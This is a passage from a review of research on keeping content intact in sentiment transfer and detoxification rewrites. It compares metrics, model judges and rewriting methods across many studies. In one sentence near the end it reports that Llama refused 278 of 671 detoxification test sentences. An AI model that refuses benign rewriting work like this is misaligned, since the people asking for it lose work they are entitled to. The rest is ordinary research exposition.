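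Mir and colleagues also masked sentiment words for human raters, who otherwise have to decide for themselves which words express sentiment. Masking raised the raters' agreement on content preservation from 0.173 to 0.297 (Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's), so it evidently removed only part of the disagreement.

The result depends on the word list. If a real list omitted "cold" or "forgot", the faithful rewrite would lose points as before. Mir and colleagues preferred a short list, because a long one would hide content words too.

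Pang identified a related problem with word lists learned from data. A classifier finds words that are more common in one collection than the other, whether or not they express the attribute. In film reviews, "romantic" is more common in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. If both words are on the list, a rewriting model could turn a horror film into a romantic one without changing the masked score.

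Masking also hides errors in the opinion itself. "The waiter was rude" and "The waiter was delicious" become identical once placeholders replace both adjectives. In a toxic comment, masking "thieves" would hide whether the rewrite keeps the accusation of theft or drops it by changing the word to "people".

*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) describes a way to score content without penalizing the requested change or relying on a word list. The method uses a language model to calculate how probable the output is as a rewrite in the requested style, as a paraphrase of the source, or as a repetition of it. If any of these is probable, the content score should be high. A copy of the source can therefore get a full content score, so a separate score is needed to detect that the sentiment or toxicity hasn't changed.

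### Embeddings trained to notice facts

Another approach is to train an encoder to ignore wording and respond to facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model rewrite each of about 83,000 texts in two ways. One version restated every fact in a different and usually much longer form. The other kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact or logical relation, for example by replacing the game Bubble Witch with Candy Crush.

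Before training, a small encoder gave the altered versions an average similarity of 0.992 to the originals and the faithful versions 0.827. It scored the altered version higher in 99.6% of the test cases. For a text A and its faithful version P, Adeola then trained it to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(A,P)/\tau}}{\sum_{D} e^{s(A,D)/\tau}}$$

where s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, here 0.05. The sum covers P, the altered version of A and the versions of other texts in the same training batch. The loss falls when A becomes more similar to P than to the rest.

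After training, the faithful versions scored 0.982 on average and the altered ones 0.950. Training moved the difference between the two in the intended direction in 98.5% of the test cases, but the encoder ranked the faithful version first in only 29.4%. The faithful versions still have the higher average because the score gaps were larger in the minority of cases the encoder ranked correctly than in the cases it got wrong.

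The test was harder than most rewriting tasks because the faithful versions were about five times as long as the originals. The untrained encoder made more errors the more a version expanded the text, so its 99.6% error rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary rewrites. Adeola also did not have people check the generated texts, some of which may contain accidental changes.

The trained encoder gives much lower scores to texts that leave facts out. The similarity score for a football summary fell from 0.910 to 0.449, although experts had rated the summary fully consistent with its article. This is a fault when judging summaries, but a score for rewriting should penalise omissions. The encoder might still penalise them too much in detoxification, where removing an insult can be right.

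Other errors became harder to detect. One summary named the right Liverpool players and staff but included false claims about a player and drug use. Its similarity to the article rose from 0.410 to 0.895, apparently because the names matched.

Training also raised most similarity scores, which makes it hard to set a minimum. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, the average similarity between contradictory sentences rose from 0.30 to 0.80. With this encoder, the average contradictory pair would pass a minimum of 0.72.

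## Whether metrics and model judges agree with human readers

Researchers usually test a content score by correlating it with human ratings of the same rewrites. A correlation of 1 means the score and the ratings rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the score tends to be higher for rewrites that people rate lower. By this test, simple similarity scores do fairly well on the outputs of real rewriting systems and very badly on examples that researchers wrote to expose the scores' weaknesses. Model judges do well on those examples, but they miss many errors in text that a model has reworded throughout.

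### What human raters have to decide

Human ratings of content preservation depend on the instructions raters receive. If a model rewrites "The pasta was cold" as "The pasta was hot", a rater could correctly say that the meaning has changed or that everything unrelated to the sentiment has survived. Pauli and colleagues asked raters to judge only the content "unrelated to the style or attribute change", on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Dropped, invented or mixed-up facts counted as faults unless the requested change made them necessary.

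The PAN 2024 raters only had to say whether two texts had the same meaning, and Protasov and colleagues later used their answers to test metrics. That question suits a comment in which "crap" becomes "poor", but it would not suit sentiment transfer, where a correct rewrite always changes the meaning. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a rewrite has one wrong name or is completely unrelated to the original.

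Raters agreed well in Pauli and colleagues' study, with a Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa) of 0.77 overall, 0.68 for sentiment and 0.76 for detoxification. Mir and colleagues' raters agreed much less about Yelp rewrites, even with the sentiment words masked. The difference probably has more to do with the texts than with the raters. Half of Pauli and colleagues' rewrites contained a deliberate error, which makes good and bad rewrites easier to tell apart, though the team also recruited workers who had done careful work for them before.

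Raters can agree on how common errors are and still disagree on which rewrites contain them. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four natural language processing researchers judged 282 scientific claims that a model had rewritten, and accepted 81.8% as consistent with the original. The share ranged from 74.5% when the model had tried to make a claim more appealing to reviewers to 90.0% when it had only inserted a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

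Cohen's kappa was just 0.25, although another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.71. Both have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate chance. Suppose two raters each accept 82% of the rewrites and give the same answer for 78% of them. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70, which gives a kappa of 0.25. For AC1, it is 2 · 0.82 · 0.18 ≈ 0.30, which gives an AC1 of 0.69.

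In this invented example, whose figures come close to the published coefficients, each rater rejects 18% of the rewrites, but both reject only 7%. When one rater finds an error, the other agrees about 39% of the time. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that their annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. An average acceptance rate can therefore be fairly stable even when one rater's verdict on a single rewrite is weak evidence.

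### Correlations on real outputs

In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) made early use of language models to judge rewrites. They used 732 Yelp rewrites that people had already rated, 244 from each of three systems that predate large language models. To reduce the effect of prompt wording, they gave each judge eleven prompts about content and averaged its answers. The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with the human content ratings, as measured by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores.

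| Measure | Shen and colleagues' system | DeleteAndRetrieve | ARAE, another early system | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the source | 0.451 | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.339 |
| METEOR, another word-overlap score | 0.659 | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.420 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 0.656 | 0.345 | 0.191 | 0.404 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B as judge | 0.484 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The best model judge agreed with human readers slightly less than METEOR, a machine translation metric, did. The chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters barely agreed with readers, with correlations of 0.061 and 0.040. Each measure's agreement with readers also depended heavily on which system wrote the rewrites, so a correlation from one set of outputs may not hold for another.

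The model judges may have been asked the wrong question. The content prompt that Ostheimer and colleagues found agreed best with human ratings used a scale from "completely different topic" to "identical topic", and a rewritten review can praise the wrong waiter and still have an identical topic. The printed prompt also asks how well the second sentence preserves the content of the second sentence, where it apparently should say the first.

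Pauli and colleagues used the full collection that these outputs came from, 2,928 rewrites by twelve systems or settings, and a more recent judge from the Llama 3 family. They told the judge which change was requested and that unrelated content should stay the same. BLEU against the source still correlated at 0.50 with the human content ratings, and cosine similarity at 0.51. The judge's correlation was only 0.36 with the best of four prompt wordings, and between 0.17 and 0.28 with the others.

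BLEU also ranked whole systems well. It ordered about 80% of the pairs among the twelve systems the same way as the human raters, and the judge ordered 76% the same way. The corresponding values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently, were 0.61 for BLEU and 0.52 for the judge.

On other kinds of rewriting, the judge did better. Its average correlation over five sets of system outputs was 0.64, above BLEU's 0.57 but below the 0.69 of BERTScore, the embedding measure that matches individual words. On human-written rewrites, the judge had the highest average correlation, at 0.59, compared with 0.46 for cosine similarity and 0.33 for BLEU. Those rewrites came from work on formality, simplification and inappropriate arguments, so they provide little direct evidence about reviews or toxic comments. But they contain few gross failures,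 and similarity scores seem to be much less useful when the obviously bad rewrites are absent.

### A test that separates wording from content

Pauli and colleagues suspected that similarity scores seemed to work well on existing data because the bad rewrites there were also worded very differently from their sources. They therefore built a test set in which the bad rewrites are usually closer in wording to the source than the good ones. For each source sentence, they made one faithful rewrite with a large change of style and much new wording, and one that stayed close to the source but contained a content error. The pair of headlines about China's president and the Brazilian first lady comes from this set.

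The set has 500 rewrites. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, 50 for sentiment and 50 for detoxification, and had GPT-4o-mini generate the other 400 for four other tasks, such as making an email more polite. Three people rated each rewrite. The next table shows how well each measure correlates with people's content ratings on the old Yelp outputs and on the new set. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on human ratings, and the likelihood method is the researchers' own.

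| Measure | Yelp outputs | New set: sentiment | New set: detoxification | New set: all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.50 | −0.82 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.51 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | −0.38 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood method, 8 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 judge | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

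The judge went from last place to first. Its results also barely depended on the wording of the prompt this time, with all four versions between 0.80 and 0.83 over the whole set. BLEU still performed poorly when it compared rewrites with human references instead of the source, with correlations of −0.50 for sentiment and −0.45 for detoxification.

With 50 rewrites per task, the figures are imprecise. For detoxification, BLEU's −0.45 could plausibly be between about −0.65 and −0.20, and the judge's 0.72 between 0.55 and 0.83, but the two ranges are far apart. It is unclear which model was the judge. The study describes it as a 70-billion-parameter model, but its appendix names the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 under a heading that gives the size as 70 billion.

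All of these figures come from the study's first version, released in February 2025. *Mind the Style Gap*, the version published that November, keeps the main conclusion that a content score must account for the requested change. It calls the high correlations on older datasets misleading and attributes them to the nature of the test data. It also claims that the likelihood method agrees with people better than a prompted judge of similar size does, which does not rule out a much larger judge doing better still.

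BLEU's collapse follows almost directly from how the researchers built the set. To see this, sort rewrites by whether their wording is close to the source and whether their content is faithful. If a, b, c and d are the numbers in the four groups, in the order of the columns below, the correlation between closeness and faithfulness is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here are three invented sets of 100 rewrites:

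| Rewrites | Close, faithful | Close, wrong | Reworded, faithful | Reworded, wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems that often fail completely | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 0.50 |
| Pairs built to separate wording from content | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | −0.80 |
| A good model that rewords freely | 30 | 2 | 62 | 6 | 0.04 |

A score that measured only closeness of wording would do well on the first set, very badly on the second and no better than chance on the third. BLEU's results, 0.50 and −0.82, are what one would expect from such a score. They show that BLEU can't recognise content errors as such, but the −0.82 reflects the proportions the researchers chose, not how often BLEU would mislead in practice. To measure that, people would have to sort a current model's rewrites of reviews and toxic comments into the same four groups.

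The third row is probably closest to current models in English, since the better ones keep most of the content and reword more than older systems did. If so, similarity scores would mostly measure how much a model rewords, and would not consistently favour either better or worse rewrites.

Taking the requested change into account is not enough by itself, as the likelihood method's near-zero result for sentiment shows. The method compares the three probabilities described earlier token by token: for a rewrite with the requested change ($p^s$), a paraphrase ($p^{pa}$) and a repetition ($p^r$). Over the n tokens of a rewrite, it averages the logarithm of the highest one:

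$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\left(p_i^{s},\, p_i^{pa},\, p_i^{r}\right)$$

A score that averages log-probabilities across tokens can stay high despite a single bad token. Suppose a near-copy has eleven words with a probability of 0.95 each and one wrong name with a probability of 0.001. Its score is about −0.62. A faithful rewrite in twelve fresh words, each with a probability of 0.4, scores lower, at about −0.92. This may explain the result for sentiment, because the researchers had put fresh wording into their faithful versions.

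### Detoxification in nine languages

Protasov and colleagues tested metrics on a much larger but ordinary dataset, the human ratings from PAN 2024, which cover 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems. Plain cosine similarity between source and rewrite had the highest correlation with the content ratings in five languages (Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi). The researchers called this result surprising because they had expected their weighted combination of similarity to the source and to the reference to do better.

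This is consistent with the same kind of score failing on Pauli and colleagues' pairs. The 20 systems ranged from word deletion to prompted models, and the worst entries lost the meaning of many sentences, much like the old systems in the first row of the invented table. A score that detects unrelated or badly damaged text will correlate with people's answers on such a mix of systems, even if it can't detect a wrong name.

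The results for the word-deletion program fit this explanation. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, people accepted nearly all of its outputs as faithful, so closeness to the source was a good sign. They accepted fewer in English, Spanish and Ukrainian, and plain similarity was not the best measure in any of those three. A score that favours near-copies should do best where people accept near-copies as faithful, but six languages are too few to prove the connection.

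Correlations are also hard to compare between languages when the ratings are yes or no. If a share p of the rewrites keeps the meaning, a measure that gives every rewrite a different score and ranks all the good ones above all the bad ones has a rank correlation of only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

This is 0.87 if half the rewrites are good and 0.52 if 90% are. A metric could therefore seem to work worse in one language only because the systems produced more good rewrites in that language.

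The joint score that PAN used in 2024 had the lowest correlation with people's joint ratings in all nine languages, even though it measured content by plain similarity. Its other two factors explain most of this. The "fluency" factor, chrF, measures resemblance to the human reference, and it had almost no correlation with people's fluency ratings in five languages, including English. In every language except English, the toxicity factor also agreed less well with people than the version PAN adopted in 2025 did.

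In a product, the factor that varies most in proportion has the largest influence on the ranking. Take two rewrites that are equally clean, with a toxicity factor of 0.9:

| Rewrite | Similarity to source | chrF against reference | Product with toxicity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less faithful, worded like the reference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| More faithful, worded differently | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

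The second rewrite scores about 1.2 times as high as the first on the content factor, but the first scores twice as high on chrF, so it gets the higher overall score. A good content score can't help much if the formula multiplies it by a number that varies more and measures something else.

Protasov and colleagues tried two replacement metrics, both combining the new toxicity factor with XCOMET-lite, a smaller version of the translation metric XCOMET. The one that also included the weighted similarity score agreed best with people in five languages, while the one without a separate content score did best in the other four, including English. The researchers recommend XCOMET models for measuring content as well, because their results were more consistent across languages than those of plain similarity.

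They also compared their metrics with six model judges, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on the outputs of only six of the systems. The weighted similarity score beat all six judges on content in six of the nine languages. On toxicity, the new classifier score beat all six judges only in Chinese. A model that is good at judging which of two comments is more offensive may therefore be worse than an embedding at judging whether they mean the same thing.

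The content prompt did not include the fact that the second text was a detoxified version of the first. It contained a question about whether the two had the same meaning and two solved examples, one of which treats "Why do you behave like an asshole?" and "Why do you act so bad?" as equivalent. It gave no other guidance on how much lost anger is acceptable. Pauli and colleagues' judge was given the change the user had requested, which may be one reason it did better. However, the PAN raters had a similarly plain question, so the omission alone can't explain why the judges' ratings differed from theirs.

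Training a judge on human ratings helped. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the ratings of the 14 remaining systems, and its content judgments were the best or nearly the best in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. However, all the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so the training data included human ratings of other rewrites of each test sentence. This made the test easier, because the judge could have learned, for example, that a particular comment is hard to detoxify without losing its point.

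The best measure can also change within one language. Nearly every judge beat the new toxicity score on the Russian sentences from PAN 2024, but the score beat both judges the researchers tried on data from an older Russian competition with 15 systems and 875 sentences.

### Errors that judges miss in reworded text

Most of the faulty rewrites in Pauli and colleagues' test set stay close to their sources. Their errors are hard to detect with BLEU, but a model judge can probably spot them easily because little else changed. The set contains few heavily reworded texts with subtle errors, which a chat model that rewords everything is more likely to produce.

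In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested judges on passages that combined a small change in meaning with rewording elsewhere. The test, run in November 2026 with a method called Semantic Audit, used 80 passages of 47 to 262 words from a public collection of model-written text. Kaliutau made one small change in each passage to how strong, frequent or precise a claim was, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent water". Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest of the passage but had to copy the altered sentence word for word.

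Four judges compared each altered version with the original passage and decided whether it preserved the meaning. They judged the planted change on its own, then the same change in the reworded passage, and then the reworded passage again with a checklist added to the prompt. Every version contained the planted change, so the judges should have rejected all of them. The table shows how many each judge wrongly approved.

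| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable answer both with and without rewording, rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. No judge approved a planted change on its own but rejected it in the reworded passage. Gemma was judging its own rewording, which might have made it lenient, but it also approved almost half of the planted changes that came without rewording, and DeepSeek approved nearly as many of the reworded passages as Gemma did.

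Sometimes a judge identified the change and approved it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected this change on its own because it altered the claim. In the reworded passage, it approved the same sentence and called the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It had switched from checking whether each claim was the same to checking whether the passage had the same general message.

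Rewording also introduced other errors. Of 24 reworded passages checked, 20 had a possible further change of meaning. This gave the judges more reasons to reject the passages, so their approvals are harder to defend, but it also means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of new wording. The planted change was still clear in 22 of the 24 passages, though in one passage the next sentence made it less clear by giving an exception to "always".

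Every test passage contained an error, so the results are not error rates for ordinary rewriting. Suppose that 20% of a model's rewrites contained such an error and that the judge approved every faithful one. If the judge missed errors as often as DeepSeek did in reworded passages, 16% of the approved rewrites would be wrong. At Qwen's rate, 8% would be. Researchers who use a judge to filter training data, as *LLM in the Loop* did with hate speech, could keep that share of faulty pairs without noticing.

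Judges given the checklist were told to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim, and to reject any rewrite that added or dropped a claim "even if the overall topic and gist match". The checklist lowered wrongful approvals by 24 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek. Some rejections may have been for the unplanned changes rather than the planted one. Those rejections would still be correct, but they could make the checklist seem better at finding small changes than it is.

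It is unknown how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. Kaliutau's only examples of acceptable rewriting were passages with a changed heading, so a judge that rejected all heavy rewording would still have scored perfectly. In the reworded condition, GLM accepted 74 of 78 changed headings without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, which is weak evidence that the checklist makes it too strict. Only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's preset standards for complete answers and correct verdicts on the control texts. However, the 36 missing verdicts could not have reversed the direction of any of the eight, whatever they had been.

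None of the passages was a review to be made positive or a toxic comment to be made polite. Similar changes do occur in such rewrites, as when GPT-4o-mini dropped an accusation of lying. A judge that compares only the general message could easily approve that omission. Kaliutau's checklist would need an exception for these tasks, because as written it would reject every correct sentiment transfer for changing what the reviewer claims. In the soup example, the exception would have to let the model change the soup's temperature but not the ten minutes it took to arrive.

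## Methods that change the attribute and keep the content

A method can keep more of the wording just by making the model edit less, which may leave more comments toxic, so keeping more wording does not by itself show that the method reduced avoidable content loss. The best evidence of a real improvement is for choosing among several rewrites and for training with a reward for preserving content. Restricting the model to small edits mostly reduces content loss by leaving more comments toxic.

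### Prompts that list what must stay

The easiest method to use is a longer prompt. Xu, Suzuki and Fukumoto (2025), in *Disentanglement or Entanglement, which is Better for TST*, split a sentiment request into two steps. They first asked Llama 3.2 which part of a sentence expresses the sentiment and which part doesn't depend on it, then asked it to change the first part and preserve the second. The table compares this with a one-step request, giving attribute accuracy before the slash and BLEU against the source after it. Each test has 500 sentences.

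| Test | One-step request | Content identified first | Better of two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, negative to positive | 78.2 / 13.6 | 76.2 / 31.4 | 82.2 / 20.6 |
| Yelp, positive to negative | 81.4 / 20.6 | 76.6 / 38.3 | 91.4 / 29.7 |
| Amazon, negative to positive | 74.4 / 16.4 | 74.6 / 34.4 | 81.0 / 21.7 |
| Amazon, positive to negative | 70.6 / 24.3 | 62.8 / 40.2 | 84.6 / 27.8 |

Identifying the content before rewriting raised BLEU by 16 to 18 points in every test. When the target was positive, accuracy fell by at most 2 points and a Llama 3.3 judge gave the rewrites higher content scores, so the method probably reduced avoidable content loss. When the target was negative, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points and the judge's content scores also fell, so the model seems mainly to have edited less.

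The method requires one extra request per sentence. It also depends on the model separating content from sentiment, which is hard for a complaint like "The soup was cold". In code repair, which doesn't require this separation, the preservation instruction that Zhu and colleagues tested improved both the edits and the share of working programs.

### Editing only the words that carry the attribute

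Another approach is to mark the toxic words to direct the model to them. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, built a PAN system that looks up each word in a list of toxic terms and puts tags around the matches. A version of mT0-XL trained for detoxification then rewrites the sentence, and a classifier estimates the probability that the result is toxic. If that probability is above 0.5, the model runs again.

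With tags but no classifier check, the system had an English accuracy of 0.899 and a similarity of 0.676. After the team trained the rewriter further and added the check, accuracy rose to 0.922 but similarity fell to 0.604, a drop about three times as large as the gain in accuracy. Because the team made both changes together, the figures can't show how much each contributed.

The check tests only for toxicity, and some second attempts produced "Please be kind" regardless of the input. Even with tags, the system turned a crude insult to New Zealanders into "New Zealanders need to get a mention", which has no clear connection to the original. Processing one language took about an hour on a high-end GPU.

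Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to suggest edits within single sentences. Each edit makes sense by itself, so a writer can accept one and reject another. The reward scores every edit for similarity and fluency, among other things, and the whole argument for appropriateness. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were nearly as appropriate as fully rewritten ones. This approach takes extra rounds and more of the writer's time, but a writer who notices that one edit has dropped a reason can undo that edit and keep the rest.

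### Choosing among several rewrites

A model that drops a detail in one attempt may keep it in the next, so a system can generate several rewrites and choose the best. The last column of the sentiment table comes from a simple version of this method. Llama 3.2 rewrote each sentence twice, once after identifying its content and once after a general analysis of what it conveys. Llama 3.3, a much larger model, scored both rewrites from 0 to 100 for sentiment, content and fluency, and the system kept the one whose three scores had the higher product.

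In all four tests, the method beat the one-step request by 4 to 14 points of accuracy and 4 to 9 points of BLEU. It therefore reduced avoidable loss, at least as far as BLEU can measure. The judge's content scores also rose, but they are weak evidence because the same judge had chosen the rewrites. The method needs four requests to the small model instead of one, plus six scores from the large model.

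### AMEND, a system with minimum scores

Wang's detoxification system, AMEND, generates more varied candidates and refuses to trade away too much content. It gives the same model three different prompts:

- The minimal editor replaces or removes toxic words and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- The tone rewriter keeps the writer's stance but turns hostility into firm, civil language.
- The semantic paraphraser can restructure the sentence but has to keep names, facts, negations and requests.

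Three critics then score each candidate, one for toxicity, one for content and one for fluency. The critics are the same model with other prompts, and their input doesn't show which of the three prompts produced the candidate. AMEND then applies the minimum scores (0.72 for content, 0.70 for fluency) and the weighted ranking described earlier.

Wang tested the parts of the system on 100 ParaDetox sentences and ran each set-up three times. For each sentence, the joint score multiplies the toxicity result, word overlap with the human reference and fluency.

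| Set-up | Free of listed toxic words | Word overlap with source | Word overlap with reference | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal editor only | 58.7% | 0.901 | 0.778 | 0.462 |
| Tone rewriter only | 75.3% | 0.759 | 0.710 | 0.539 |
| Semantic paraphraser only | 69.7% | 0.791 | 0.728 | 0.514 |
| Selection from all three, one round | 80.0% | 0.798 | 0.738 | 0.589 |
| Selection, up to three rounds | 81.0% | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.595 |

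Selecting among the three prompts' rewrites left less toxicity and kept more of the original wording than using the tone rewriter or the paraphraser alone. It removed more toxicity than the minimal editor but kept less of the wording. The minimal editor supplied 57% of the selected rewrites, the tone rewriter 36%, and the paraphraser 7%. Small edits are often enough, and the other two prompts are useful mainly where a small edit fails.

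Further rounds of rewriting raised the joint score by only 0.006, which is small enough to be chance. They could also undo earlier progress. In one case, the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second.

The lighter version, AMEND Lite, therefore stops after one round unless toxic words remain, in which case the minimal editor makes one attempt to repair them. The system accepts the repair only if it meets both minimums and either lowers the toxicity score or leaves fewer toxic words without raising the score. On 100 new sentences, Lite had a joint score of 0.660, compared with 0.611 for the three-round version. The share of rewrites free of listed words rose from 81.7% to 87.7%, and word overlap with the source rose from 0.794 to 0.807.

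Lite improved on both counts, but the reason is unclear. It averaged only 1.007 rounds per sentence, so the repair step rarely ran. Some of the gain may come from the settings, which Wang tuned on 30 other sentences.

The method requires considerable computation for such short texts. When run on its own, Lite needs about 12 requests per sentence: three to assess the input, three to write candidates, and three to criticise each of roughly two distinct candidates. In the test, where it could reuse the assessments of the input, Lite took 38 seconds per sentence on an Apple computer, compared with 55 for the three-round version.

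These results come from a single compressed model with 4 billion parameters, which both wrote and criticised the candidates. No people rated the rewrites. The toxicity test used a word list, so a politely worded insult would pass. The content test measured the overlap of single words, so dropping a "not" would barely lower a rewrite's score.

Wang also did not test how often the content critic catches an altered name, claim or negation. The critic's prompt mentions all three, but the critic could still be as lenient as Kaliutau's judges were without a checklist.

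### Training on rewriting data

Fine-tuning on even a few hundred human rewrites worked well in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, but collecting enough examples for many kinds of rewriting requires automatic checks. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used edits from Wikipedia's revision history, with the editors' summaries as instructions. It also used rewrites generated by a language model, for a total of 24,384 examples.

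They checked content with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. If the source doesn't imply the rewrite, the rewrite has probably added something. If the rewrite doesn't imply the source, it has probably left something out. They corrected or discarded examples that failed either check.

Shu and colleagues then used the same two checks to train a reward model. A rewrite counted as good only if it scored at least 0.7 in both directions and changed enough of the text, which prevented the model from succeeding by copying the original. Five language experts rated outputs for 80 texts on a scale from 0 to 2.

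| Version | Followed the instruction | Preserved content |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 tuned on general instructions | 1.489 | 1.719 |
| PaLM 2 tuned on the rewriting data | 1.641 | 1.777 |
| The same, then trained with the reward | 1.648 | 1.835 |
| Human expert | 1.833 | 1.949 |

Both ratings rose at each step. With only 80 texts, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the automatic scores on 1,629 texts suggest that the reward helped. The score for omissions was 0.84 for the general model, fell to 0.79 after tuning on the rewriting data, and rose to 0.87 with the reward. The reward-trained model also changed more of the wording than the other two, so it didn't preserve content by editing less.

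The tests covered formality, paraphrasing, shortening and similar tasks. The method would suit detoxification, but in sentiment transfer its checks would reject every correct rewrite, as Kaliutau's checklist would. Such training also did not end the problem. *HyperEdit* (2025) lists RewriteLM among models that sometimes edit too much or alter irrelevant content, and proposes a further training objective for precise, minimal edits.

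Training a model on rewrites that haven't been checked for content can make it lose content. In *DetoxLLM*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) had ChatGPT write non-toxic versions of toxic texts and filtered them only for toxicity. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these pairs and another on the human-written ParaDetox pairs. On the ParaDetox test set, the model trained on ChatGPT's pairs scored 1.4 points higher on accuracy (93.9 against 92.5) but about 26 points lower on similarity (60.7 against 86.3).

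The comparison favours the ParaDetox model, which had trained on rewrites from the same benchmark. On texts from other platforms, it left far more toxicity, with an accuracy of 73.2 against 92.0. Human raters judged 67.5% of the main DetoxLLM model's rewrites good, compared with 40.6% for an older model trained on ParaDetox. The main DetoxLLM model's low similarity therefore partly reflects harmless rewording.

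*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on about 17,800 pairs in 15 languages. Most of the pairs were machine-translated or model-written, and all were filtered for similarity. Each input comes with a list of its toxic words and the three most similar solved examples. The prompt lists four steps: find the toxic parts, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

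In the nine languages with human-written pairs, the solved examples raised the joint score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.562 to 0.584, a gain of about 0.02. The larger model scored 0.643 with examples, and the step-by-step prompt raised this to 0.650, a gain of about 0.01. The abstract reports gains of 0.081 from the examples and 0.088 from the step-by-step prompt, but both figures include the switch from the smaller model to the larger one.

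In the competition, the system's joint score in those languages was 0.685, compared with 0.675 for the fine-tuned mT0-XL. Even that lead is doubtful, because the system generated three rewrites per sentence and used the human reference to select the one with the highest joint score. A new comment would have no such reference. The result is therefore weak evidence that the training itself reduced content loss.

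### Rewards that include content

The developers of GemDetox left reinforcement learning for future work. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification* (a different team from the one that studied sentiment words in 2021), used it with a reward for both goals. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,000 ParaDetox pairs, a fifth of the training set, after removing pairs with low similarity. The model then wrote four rewrites y of each toxic sentence x, and each rewrite received the reward

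$$R(x, y) = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NonToxic}(y) + \mathrm{Sim}(x, y)$$

where NonToxic is a classifier's probability, Sim is embedding similarity and λ sets the weight on toxicity. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the same sentence. It makes above-average rewrites more likely and below-average ones less likely, so this stage needs no human rewrites.

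| Training | Accuracy | Similarity to source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 58.3 | 52.4 | 99.0 |
| Reward only | 78.1 | 70.2 | 96.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 |
| Fine-tuning on a fifth of the pairs, then reward, λ = 5 | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| The same with λ = 1 | 92.9 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 |

In the first row, Llama's accuracy is low because it refused 278 of the 671 test sentences, and each refusal counted as a failure to detoxify. Of the 393 sentences it did rewrite, 99.5% passed the toxicity classifier. Its similarity score, which leaves out refusals, is low because it reworded so heavily, even though the prompt told it to preserve the meaning and use similar phrasing.

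With λ = 1, reward training beat fine-tuning on all the pairs by 7 points of accuracy and 1 point of similarity. With λ = 5, it also scored higher on both measures on two other datasets. For example, on texts from DetoxLLM's dataset, accuracy rose from 64.5 to 71.0 and similarity from 78.5 to 83.3. By these measures, the reward reduced avoidable loss.

Changing λ, by contrast, only trades accuracy against similarity. Raising it from 1 to 5 gained 3 points of accuracy and lost 2 points of similarity. This is much more gradual than the sudden switch to wholesale rewriting that Ziegenbein and colleagues saw in 2024, perhaps because fine-tuning had already taught the model to make small edits.

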